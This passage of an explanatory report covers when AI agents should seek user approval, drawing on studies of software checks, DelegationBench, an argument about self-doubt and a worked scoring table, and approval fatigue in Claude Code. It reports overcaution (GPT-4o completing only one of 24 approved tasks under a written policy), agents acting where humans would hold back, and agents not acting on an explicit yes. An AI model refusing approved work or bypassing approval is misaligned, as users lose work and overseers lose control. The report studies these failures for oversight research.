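With the software checks, every model blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability was 75% to 92%. Written instructions alone had erratic effects, and GPT-4o became so cautious with them that it completed only one of the 24 approved tasks.

The comparison is not entirely fair to written instructions. The agents with software checks were also told to proceed if the user had already approved the action, while the agents with only a written policy were not. This may account for much of the difference in usability. The prompt without a policy told agents to work efficiently and not to delay, so the figures for that prompt probably understate how cautious the models would normally be.

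The labels also depend on a strict policy. A user who says "Pay a $5,000 bonus to Sarah Smith" has arguably approved the payment, but the test counts it as hazardous until the user confirms. There are 24 approved tasks, so each one changes the usability score by about four percentage points. The results are decent evidence that software checks can raise the blocking rate across quite different models, but weak evidence about how they affect ordinary work.

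### Do agents ask when they should?

Agents may ask less often in practice than their answers to a questionnaire suggest. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models proposed actions and asked whether to carry out each one, get permission, request a missing fact or refuse. He then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but put a question to the user in only 4.2% of its runs. The cause is unclear because the two versions differed in several ways, including whether the prompt mentioned permission.

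The models took some account of reversibility. Making an action irreversible, for instance by replacing a move to the trash with a permanent deletion, reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. However, 13 of the 24 pairs of scenarios behind these figures also differed in some other way.

Pochampally also compared the models' judgements with those of three computer science students. The models would have acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most students would have held back, and would have held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most students would have acted. The students agreed only moderately with one another, so these percentages are not clear-cut error rates.

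When the instructions contained an explicit rule, the three models tested on it chose correctly at least 97% of the time. This suggests that operators should specify when an agent must ask, rather than let the agent decide. The cases were simple, though, and GPT-4o's response to a vaguer policy shows that operators still need to test the wording.

### Should an agent's doubts overrule its conclusions?

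An agent's own criticism can also be a reason to pause. Agolli argues that when an agent judges that its reasoning was probably faulty, this judgment can justify checking or delay without forcing the agent to drop its conclusion. Agolli calls a rule that would force it to do so the veto.

In the argument's invented example, a reliable evaluator has warned about 1,000 conclusions. The warnings are right in 900 cases, so the other 100 conclusions are sound. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. The agent also has an internal signal, which is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If it keeps only those 140, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

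The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a separate check. The table divides the 140 conclusions by the self-assessment's verdict. The last two columns compare reporting each conclusion immediately with checking it first, which costs 0.2 and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound.

| Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound | Score if unchecked | Score if checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
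| Approves | 38 | 1 | 37 | 30.2 |
| Rejects | 57 | 44 | 13 | 36.8 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But letting it veto conclusions would matter only for the 101 it rejects that the agent would otherwise keep, and 57 of those rejections are wrong. Discarding all 101 would lower the score from 50 to 37. The rejections are still useful for choosing which conclusions to check.

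The case for the veto is strongest when the agent has no such signal. Even if it knows that some warnings are wrong, it can't tell which, so it must either drop every conclusion, which scores 0, or keep them all, which scores −800. An agent allowed to ignore criticism could also reason in a circle, dismissing each warning because it conflicts with the conclusion in doubt. Agolli concedes that no study has yet shown that a current system has the kind of signal the argument requires.

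High stakes strengthen the case for the veto. The example counts gains and losses equally. If acting on an unsound conclusion loses w instead of 1, the rejected group is worth 57 − 44w without checking, which is negative once w exceeds about 1.3. So an agent that must either delete a database or leave it alone, and can't check first, should leave it alone if it has doubts, even if it has the signal. With a reliable check, the rejected group is worth 36.8 whatever w is, which is better than either dropping the conclusions or acting on them unchecked.

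Agolli's position allows for this, because it gives self-criticism more authority over actions than over beliefs. The disk-cleaning agent could still believe that "exports-old" was disposable but postpone deleting it because it doubted its own reasoning.

### Approvals given without attention

The decision rule assumes that a person's answer settles whether the agent should act, but people who face a long series of requests may approve them without reading them. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It published that figure in August 2026, when it made automated review the default for many users of its coding agent.

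That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe. A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hightower (2026) attributes the overall figures to a study by Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval. The figures also omit how many safe commands the classifier blocked, so they don't cover every drawback of relying on it.

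If an approver catches only a share h of wrong actions, asking for approval beats acting only when

c < h × (1 − p) × L.

With c at 0.5 and h at 13.6%, asking is never worthwhile when L is 1. When L is 99, it is worthwhile only if p is below about 96%. If the approver caught every wrong action, that threshold would be 99.5%. Even when the agent asks, about 86% of wrong actions would still go ahead. A high-stakes action therefore needs a safeguard, such as a backup or a delay before it takes effect, that is more reliable than one more prompt in a long series.

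Asking about fewer actions may also make each answer more reliable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts actions by reversibility and impact, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual prompts. People may read a plan more carefully than a single command, but plans may also contain more to object to.

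The wording of the question also affects whether an agent acts on the answer. When agents in DelegationBench asked a simple question about permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led them to act in 117 of 120 cases. The same reply led them to act 65% of the time when they had offered an alternative, and only 33% when they had asked about timing. A good request for approval therefore names one action and its consequences. For example, "May I permanently delete exports-old (62 GB), which has no backup that I can find?" gives the finance team a reason to look inside the folder before approving, whereas they might quickly say yes to "May I clean up the disk?"
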